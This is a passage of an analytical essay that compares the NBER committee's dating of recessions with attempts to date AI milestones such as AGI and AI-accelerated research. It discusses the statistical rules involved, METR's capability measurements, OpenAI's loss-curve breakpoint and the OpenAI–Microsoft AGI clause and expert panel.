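The rules gave conflicting signals about the stalled labor market of 2025. In September, the investment bank UBS put the probability of a recession at 93% based on "hard data", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *UBS gives America a recession checkup and sees a 93% probability*. The real-time Sahm indicator was 0.43 in November, just below its threshold. It has no reading for October because a government shutdown stopped the household survey.

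The Sahm reading then fell every month, to 0.07 in June 2026, and the version that uses revised data was at 0.00 in September. Chauvet and Piger's model gave a recession probability of 0.18% for February 2026 and 0.60% for June. A recession in late 2025 would fit those figures only if it had ended by February. These figures and continued GDP growth make it unlikely that the committee will eventually find one.

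The Sahm readings are weaker evidence than they look. In 2024, immigration probably pushed unemployment up and made the rule too sensitive. Since then, immigration has fallen sharply and the labor force has shrunk, so the same threshold may now be too hard to reach. A low reading also doesn't rule out a recession. Employ America pointed out that people usually design such rules to avoid false alarms, so a recession can be under way before a rule signals it.

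### Defining a recession by slack

Some disagreements between rules come from different definitions of a recession. The committee looks for a fall in economic activity, whereas the Sahm rule is based on a rise in unemployment, which is one measure of slack. Romer and Romer propose that the NBER define a recession as a large and rapid increase in slack.

Their argument starts from how fast the economy normally grows. If normal growth is 3% a year and a shock subtracts two percentage points, output still rises by 1%. If normal growth is 0.5%, a one-point shock makes output fall by 0.5%. The present definition could count the smaller shock as a recession and ignore the larger one.

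This happened in Japan, where the central bank estimated that potential output grew by only about 0.8% a year between 2012 and 2019. Romer and Romer found four episodes in that period that might count as recessions if the test were falling GDP, but unemployment did not rise in any of them and drifted down throughout. Only the sharp fall in output in the second quarter of 2014 might also count under the slack definition. France and Germany in 2012–2013 and Italy in 2018 had similar small declines in output without a noticeable rise in unemployment.

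In the modern United States, normal growth has been fast enough that output falls only when slack rises sharply, so the new definition would change little there. It could still reduce conflicts between output and employment. One can grow for years while the other does not, because their trends often differ, but slack in labor and slack in production usually move together.

The main difficulty is measurement. Romer and Romer used the gaps between actual and potential GDP and between actual unemployment and its "natural" rate. Nobody observes potential GDP or the natural rate, so the two relied on Congressional Budget Office estimates, which are quarterly and start in 1949. Revising those estimates could change a recession's dates even if output and unemployment stayed the same. The proposal would therefore improve the definition of a recession but make the evidence for one less direct. The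 rise in unemployment in 2025, about half a percentage point, was probably too small and slow to count as a recession under either approach.

### The case for replacement

Hamilton gives three reasons to automate dating: speed, protection from political suspicion, and a clearer idea of what a recession is. On October 13, 1992, Al Gore, then a vice-presidential candidate, spoke of the worst economic performance since the Great Depression. The recession had ended in March 1991, but the committee did not announce this until December 22, 1992, seven weeks after the election. Hamilton knew of no accusation that the committee had timed an announcement for political reasons, but a rule fixed in advance would remove the possibility.

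A statistical rule would protect only the dates, since someone would still have to choose the rule. The methods in Hamilton's record put the start of one recession anywhere from the second quarter of 2007 to February 2008. Someone would also have to decide whether to keep a date after the data are revised. Reapplying a rule to revised figures might have moved the 2001 peak several times, while keeping the first date would bring back the question of how long to wait before setting one.

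The rules also depend on the committee. Bry and Boschan copied the NBER's procedure, and other designers chose thresholds that separated NBER recessions from expansions. The two-regime model of GDP is a partial exception because its estimates don't use the NBER's dates, but Hamilton and Chauvet still judged it by how well it matched those dates. If a rule replaced the committee, there would be no outside standard to show when the rule had stopped working.

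Rules can stop working suddenly. James Stock and Mark Watson, who both later served on the committee, began publishing monthly recession probabilities in 1988. Their forecasting model relied partly on the gap between interest rates on companies' short-term debt and on Treasury bills, which had jumped before every recession in their data. That gap barely moved before the 1990 recession, and their forecasts three and six months ahead never put the chance of recession above 50%. On August 20, 2008, a model by Jonathan Wright that used the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates put the chance of recession at 10%, when one had been under way for months. The same gap pointed to a recession in 2022, but none followed, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025).

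Those were forecasts, and forecasting a recession is harder than recognizing one that has already begun. Stock and Watson's separate index of current conditions did signal the 1990 recession by November of that year, five months before the committee announced it. But recognition rules can work poorly in an unusual episode. In 2020, Hamilton and Chauvet's GDP rule could not have been used to assess the first quarter until second-quarter GDP came out at the end of July. The committee was able to announce the peak on June 8 because monthly figures for employment, income and consumer spending already showed a steep fall, and it was free to make an exception to its usual requirement on duration.

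A rule for dating AI milestones would be harder to develop than one for recessions, because there are no earlier arrivals to fit it to. Researchers can check a recession rule against dozens of dated recessions and count its false alarms. A threshold for transformative AI or full automation of labor would have to come from the definition alone, and researchers couldn't test it before using it.

For recessions, the evidence favors using rules alongside the committee, particularly to speed up the dating of troughs. Hamilton recommends them as a supplement, and Romer and Romer want less judgment without eliminating it. Romer and Romer suggest that the NBER give approximate figures for how large and fast a decline must normally be, state roughly how much weight each indicator gets, and consider the results of a two-regime model. The committee could still depart from these guidelines after a terrorist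 attack or extreme weather, but everyone would see that it had.

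## Which AI milestones have a date that could be found?

Anyone choosing a rule or appointing a committee first needs to know what kind of event they are dating. Recessions start and end at turning points, whereas most AI milestones are threshold crossings. A few are changes in growth rate, where something already rising begins to rise faster.

A measurement error that is the same every month does not affect the date of a turning point, because the highest month stays the highest. The same error can shift the estimated date of a threshold crossing by years. If a quantity grows by 2% a year and researchers measure it 4% too low, they will date the crossing about two years late.

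A change of growth rate takes the longest to confirm, because ordinary fluctuations hide it. Let s be the typical deviation of quarterly growth from its average, and d the size of the acceleration, both in percentage points at annual rates. The average over n quarters has a standard error of s/√n, so the acceleration reaches two standard errors when:

n = (2s/d)²

For US GDP, s is about 3.4 points, based on Hamilton's figures. A one-point acceleration would take about 46 quarters, or more than eleven years, to confirm. A two-point acceleration would take about three years, and a ten-point one would show in the first quarter. Real waits would be longer, because the formula assumes that quarters are independent and that researchers know the old average exactly.

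### Transformative AI

The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from the original definition of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave that definition in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

This definition of transformative AI combines a cause with an effect that may come much later. Suppose a company builds a system in 2030 that reshapes the economy in the 2040s. Transformative AI would have existed in 2030, but nobody could have known it then. A dating body would have to confirm the transition first and then work back to the system that started it, and it might find that no single system did. It would also have to decide how large a transition must be to count. Dating the transition could be hard too, since historians have never agreed on when the industrial revolution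 began.

Later versions replaced the historical comparison with a number. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on forecasting transformative AI from biological anchors described AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) used 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth. At that rate an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

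Economic growth of 30% a year would be obvious without a committee, but the start of the acceleration would be much harder to date. If growth climbed from 3% to 30% over fifteen years, the transition could date from the year growth first left its old range, the year it rose fastest, or the year it reached 30%, and those years might be a decade apart. A high growth rate is also not enough to identify the transition, because an economy recovering from a war or a deep slump can grow very fast for a year without any new technology.

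### Full automation of labor

The best-known forecasts of full automation come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

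The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the milestone for tasks by 2047 and of the one for occupations by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap is therefore evidence of how people respond to the wording, not of how long employers would take to adopt the machines.

Adoption can add decades. Inventors developed automatic telephone switching in the late nineteenth century. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's research on AT&T, the company did not start replacing its operators with mechanical switches until the late 1910s, and it converted its last manual exchange in 1978. The work could be automated by about 1890 but was not fully automated until almost ninety years later. Even the earlier date is debatable, because the first switches suited small exchanges better than big cities and were not necessarily cheaper than operators.

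Cotra expects a much shorter delay within the AI industry. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, because AI companies, chip designers and chip manufacturers want to automate their own work. Her milestone, an AI population that could survive without people, requires the machines to be in place, which she considers an advantage. But full automation covers every occupation, including nursing, teaching and policing, where employers have less freedom to replace people and customers may not want them to.

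The version that only requires automation to be feasible would not show up in official statistics, because a job that a machine could do but a person still does looks the same in an employment survey as a job that no machine can do. The version that requires actual automation would eventually show up in employment and wages, but its date would depend on the last few occupations to be automated, which may be the least important.

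### AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. It ranks a system by how well it performs on most cognitive tasks, compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. Below these is "Emerging" AGI, which is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The levels show how widely common definitions of AGI differ.

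| Definition of AGI | Matching level |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: a model that can handle a very wide range of topics and tasks | Emerging |
| Shane Legg: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Competent |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beats a 90th-percentile professional at most tasks | Expert, judging by the percentile |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Exceptional |

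Morris and colleagues made all of these matches except the Forecasting Research Institute's. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, now calls the modest version "Minimal AGI". In November 2026 he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2028. Someone using the definition in OpenAI's charter could accept that forecast and still expect AGI much later.

None of the definitions, as written, is exact enough to give a milestone a date. OpenAI's charter does not specify whether "most" work means most tasks, most hours or most wages, or which humans the system has to outperform. Legg's version leaves open which tasks and which people count. Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can place a system on the ladder unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, which did not exist when they wrote.

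"Levels of AGI" argues that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it, because law, ethics and social resistance can delay deployment. AGI defined this way would come earlier than a milestone based on jobs, but there would be no economic evidence for dating it. OpenAI's definition falls between the two because it is about capability at economically valuable work, and the value of work is easiest to observe once a system is doing it.

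Passing a single test is much easier to date, because anyone could record the day a system first did it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed five tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues object that it is unclear whether passing all of Marcus's tasks would show that a system is AGI, though failing some of them may show that it is not.

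### Automated coders and faster research

Some forecasters prefer a milestone inside AI companies, because AI that speeds up its own development could lead to the other milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company, if it had to choose, would lay off all its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for their work.

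A reader of the group's April 2026 update objected that no company faces this choice. Near the threshold, either option would probably ruin the company, so even imagining the outcome would not settle a dispute. By the time a company would obviously prefer to lose its engineers, it would be well past the threshold. In between, losing the engineers would go from catastrophic to painful to trivial, and the definition does not specify which stage counts. The author who replied acknowledged these weaknesses and said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

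The group's own forecasters disagree about what the milestone requires. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is that an automated coder must complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that would take a person one year, while Eli Lifland's is 125 years. The estimates differ partly because the two forecasters count time differently for work that many people do in parallel. In their model, raising the requirement from one year to 125 moves the arrival date from October 2028 to December 2029.

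Accountants could compare a company's spending on AI with its payroll, as another reader suggested, but a company can spend heavily on AI as a valuable tool long before it replaces anyone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is comparable to a high salary. Yet the company's agents completed, unaided, only 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

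Anthropic has a different kind of milestone, a change in the speed of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than, say, more computing power. In a securities filing in autumn 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its investigation of Anthropic, thought the company had already met it.

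The evidence nearly meets the threshold for this milestone. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. This milestone is harder to date than a recession because it depends on what caused the gain, while the NBER's committee never has to say what caused a recession.

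The milestones sort as follows.

| Milestone | Kind of event | Trace in published series |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, by historical comparison | Usually a change of growth rate, but the definition does not require one | No specific one |
| Transformative AI, by economic growth | Change of growth rate, with an optional threshold such as 30% | GDP and world output |
| Every job could be automated | Threshold crossing | None |
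| Every job has been automated | Threshold crossing | Employment, wages, labor's share of income |
| AGI | Threshold crossing | Test scores, but no official series |
| Automated coder | Threshold crossing | None, because the choice is hypothetical |
| AI research twice as fast | Change of growth rate | Capability indexes, in part |

No milestone in the table is a turning point. The closest candidate would be the month when human employment peaked for good. The committee's method alone couldn't find that month, because no decline, however long, can prove that employment will never recover.

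### What the available series show

The economic series come from statistical agencies, but most of the AI series come from the AI companies themselves or a few outside groups. One outside group, Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one capability index.

| Series | A recent value | Main problem for dating |
|---|---|---|
| Output per job, US | Rising at nearly 4% a year in the third quarter of 2026 | Very noisy from quarter to quarter |
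| Labor's share of income, US nonfarm businesses | 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, as first reported | Was already falling long before modern AI |
| Payroll employment, US | Down 6,000 in November 2026 | Depends heavily on immigration and retirement |
| METR's task length at 80% success | 3 hours 6 minutes for a model reported in May 2026 | Software tasks only |
| Epoch AI's capability index | 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026 | No natural unit |
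| OpenAI's share of two-to-four-hour research tasks completed by agents | 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March | The company chooses and grades the tasks |

The figure for output per job is a rough calculation. It compares GDP growth, which was at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, with average job gains in 2026, which would add only about 0.5% a year to payrolls of around 160 million. Official productivity figures will differ because they use hours worked and leave out government. US productivity has averaged about 2% growth a year since the Second World War. By the formula above, detecting an acceleration of two percentage points would take about three years of data, so a single quarter is very weak evidence.

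Labor's share of income, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, looks like a more promising indicator of full automation. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners. The 53.8% figure was the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. But the share had been falling gradually since about 2000, so a dating body would have to separate AI's effect from the effects of trade, other technology and the market power of large firms. Employment data present the same problem, as they did when jobs and output diverged in 2025 and 2026.

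METR's task lengths, which it calls time horizons, measure difficulty in a clearer unit, the working time of a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model can work alone for two hours, and that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

A milestone such as "a horizon of one working week" would therefore be an ordinary threshold crossing, and its date would be only as accurate as the horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-estimated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the difference between individual human testers would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.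 If horizons double every four to four and a half months, the medians Kokotajlo and Lifland use, that error would move the date of a crossing by about five months either way.

The choice of tasks matters far more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or close to two years at the same pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the extrapolated one, so the gap in dates could be longer.

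Even the trend is hard to interpret as a rate of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress could seem to accelerate as a model series passes through the easier range, even if it had not. At the top end, evaluators are running short of suitable tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

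The labs' reports on their own productivity are closer to what an automated-researcher milestone needs, but they measure activity better than results. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, a large effect but far less than eightfold. The same collection describes a test in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed an automated benchmark.

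### Dating a bend in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, researchers at METR tried to date a change in AI progress after the fact, using figures that OpenAI had just released. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed that AI companies use it as a common measure. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Loss measures how poorly it does so on text it has not seen:

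L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or word fragment) that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

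Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, τ:

- before τ: L(t) = c + b₁ × (τ − t)
- after τ: L(t) = c − b₂ × (t − τ)

The fit uses the breakpoint, the loss at that point (c) and the two rates of decline (b₁ and b₂) that bring the lines closest to the data. The best-fitting breakpoint is in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

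A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a good fit does not prove that anything changed. The usual remedy is to compare rival curves and penalize those with more adjustable numbers. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of models that reason step by step, and found that a single straight trend best described one of them. In OpenAI's loss data, the recent fall is steep enough that some change is hard to doubt, but its size depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

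The slow line before February 2026 also describes the period poorly. At 0.022 a year, it implies a total fall of 0.07 to 0.09 over the three to four years it covers, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss dropped early, stayed roughly level for most of the period, and then dropped again. The recent fall looks like a dramatic acceleration compared with the plateau, but like a return to progress if the first drop is the baseline.

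The February 2026 date is based on model releases, and few models were released around then. By Epoch AI's list, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3. If that is right, the data cannot distinguish a change in December from one in January. The same post notes that GPT-5.5, which came out after the supposed break and is on the steep line, scores about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025 that is on the flat line.

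The underlying change in research must have come before any release. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for the two years before. On this account, ordinary progress accumulated unused, then reached the public in a few models within months. The date could be 2024, late 2025 or early 2026, depending on whether the event is the research, the training run or the release.

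The measurements are also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this, though a change in 2024 would not explain a sharp fall in 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve could be an artifact, but Don't Worry About the Vase calls that unlikely.

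The NBER's committee would want to see the change in other series, and so far most don't show it. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break at the same time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason through a problem, and that this can raise test scores while loss hardly moves. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives good evidence that scores can rise with little change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers.

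Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster from about the start of 2026, but it does not yet support the same date for AI progress as a whole.

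The researchers reached their estimate about nine months after the breakpoint, slightly slower than the committee's average for a peak. They needed only two days once they had the data, and the rest of the lag was the time OpenAI took to publish.

### Where the comparison with recessions breaks down

Full automation of labor can happen only once, so unlike recessions, it offers no past cases for testing a criterion. But smaller changes in AI may repeat from company to company, which would give a dating body cases to practice on. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argues that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The leading company changed, so a chart of the best model at each date can make two separate speedups look like one continuing acceleration.

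There is also little agreement about what caused the two speed-ups. Observers mostly credited OpenAI's to training models to reason and Anthropic's to AI agents helping with research. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's came from the same reasoning breakthrough, a year later. A committee could date both speed-ups without settling what caused them, but it could not rule on Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold, because that depends on the cause.

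A more serious difference is who supplies the data. The agencies that compile employment and GDP gain nothing from a particular recession date, and they publish on a fixed schedule. AI companies decide what to release, and their figures can help rivals or alarm regulators. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to share the loss data because it would show competitors where the company stood. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A dating committee under the same restrictions could announce a month but could not show readers why it chose that month.

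Using a data series to restrict companies would make the series less reliable. Pachocki proposed that companies commit not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica, citing Anthropic's reply, notes that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture. They might then reach a loss of 0.7 late, or never, while capabilities kept rising.

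AI researchers have an advantage over economists because they can run new tests on old models that companies have kept, while economists can't resurvey the employers of 1975 with a better questionnaire. OpenAI, for example, has tested models as far back as GPT-3.5 on its current evaluation data. If companies preserved their models and let outsiders test them, a committee could replace an outdated benchmark and still score older models on the new one. It could also look for when models crossed a threshold that nobody had thought to measure at the time.

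## Who has tried to rule on AI milestones so far?

OpenAI and Microsoft came closest to creating a body like the NBER committee. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The arrangement seems to have lapsed six months later, and there is no sign that the panel ever met. Otherwise, AI companies have mostly judged their own milestones. Outsiders have proposed an institute to look for AGI and a procedure for assessing claims about it.

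### The AGI clause

The AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI goes back to 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. OpenAI announced that July that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from there. The term "pre-AGI" mattered because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide whether it had. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

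Microsoft and OpenAI's 36-page contract defined AGI by performance at economically valuable work, in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called the test "neither concrete nor easily observable".

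By 2023 AGI seemed less fanciful, and Microsoft had invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). A new agreement in 2023 reportedly added a financial condition. In December 2024 The Information reported that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

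Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but the reported condition was the *ability* to generate them, so someone would still have had to forecast sales. It was also a poor test of AGI, because a popular product with narrow abilities could earn $100 billion, while a far more capable one could earn little if rivals sold something similar cheaply. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return on its OpenAI investments in planning documents from early 2023, although nothing public links that figure to the threshold.

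OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one high-performing model. Musk's lawsuit, which HackerNoon reproduced, suggested instead that OpenAI might already have built AGI, and objected that Microsoft kept its license because the board had not determined this.

### A panel with no published members

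OpenAI and Microsoft addressed Microsoft's worry in a new agreement, announced on October 28, 2025, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. The agreement also reduced what Microsoft stood to lose, and another agreement in April 2026 reduced it further.

| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
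|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's license | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

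*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the revenue share was 20%. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to hope the panel would disagree. Fortune called the panel a win for Microsoft.

The companies did not publish the panel's members, selection process or criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that both companies' chief executives had recently been dismissive of the concept. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said that a company crediting itself with an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". An outside panel would at least have met Nadella's objection to companies crediting themselves.

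On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement that their own agreement still stood. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026), but they did not give the definition. The 2019 text has since been made public in court, but it is unclear whether the 2023 financial condition was still in force.

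Two months later, on April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company, both concluded that the clause no longer applied. Microsoft's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) is more cautious, because the public documents do not explain why the terms changed or whether the panel keeps any function. Microsoft's rights to research methods could in principle still depend on the panel. But Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said that AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract, so that dependence has probably ended too.

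The panel probably never had a declaration to review. It could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and a verified declaration would have ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's license, which was still exclusive in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over four months after the April agreement. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI could have turned Brockman's personal belief that it had reached AGI into a formal declaration. The panel would then have had to settle the argument over Astra while OpenAI and Microsoft stood to gain from different answers.

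### How the panel differed from the recession committee

| | Recession committee | OpenAI–Microsoft panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a ruling | The committee | OpenAI, by declaring AGI |
| What money depends on it | Little, apart from some betting contracts | A revenue share and valuable technology rights |
| Are the criteria public? | Yes, but without numerical thresholds | No |
| What it decides | Whether a recession happened, and in which months it began and ended | Whether OpenAI's claim is correct |

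Only OpenAI could start the process, so the panel could correct a premature claim of AGI but could not have acted if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, or if a competitor had built it first. The NBER committee, by contrast, can announce a recession that the government denies.

The published terms also gave the panel no power to date AGI's arrival. The revenue share was to last until the panel verified the claim, so the date that mattered was the date of the panel's decision. This makes sense in a contract, because if a panel could rule in 2028 that AGI had arrived in 2026, the companies would have to argue over two years of payments already made. But a historian or a forecaster wants to know when AGI arrived, and the published terms gave the panel no reason to find out.

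Courts and arbitrators regularly settle disputes over large sums, so the money need not have made the panel unworkable. But judges apply published law and usually explain their decisions, while the companies did not promise to publish the panel's criteria or reasons. Outsiders would have had little basis for trusting its answer, even if its members were entirely independent.

### Companies as their own judges

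OpenAI has since turned to milestones it can define itself. In autumn 2025 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported that they would "define what that means" rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met a more modest goal, an "automated research intern".

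The figures OpenAI published two months later make the claim plausible but don't settle it. In October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, just under half of the research tasks that would take a person a few hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An intern could have a similar record, doing some jobs well and needing help with others. Whether the agents are at an intern's level depends on how many of the same tasks a human intern would finish alone.

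OpenAI has also changed the wording of its next goal. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki were describing AI that could do a "significant fraction" of the company's research alongside people by March 2028, according to VKTR. That is a much easier target than a fully autonomous researcher. In September OpenAI was again aiming for an "automated AI researcher". If the company announces in 2028 that it has succeeded, readers will need to know which goal it means.

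A company can reasonably set its own engineering goals, and a narrow goal with a deadline is easier to check than AGI. Problems arise when outsiders use the announcement as evidence of when a milestone arrived, because the same people chose the goal, measured progress and decided it was enough.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own research. In October 2026 it reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders,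 said a major factor in the lab's recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both accounts could be true. AI might contribute a lot to each new model while progress stays on trend, because the remaining problems are harder or because AI has replaced other kinds of effort. The lab could also have seen a change between the two statements. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the index is internal. Anyone dating the start of self-improving AI from company statements would get a different answer for Google depending on the month they looked.

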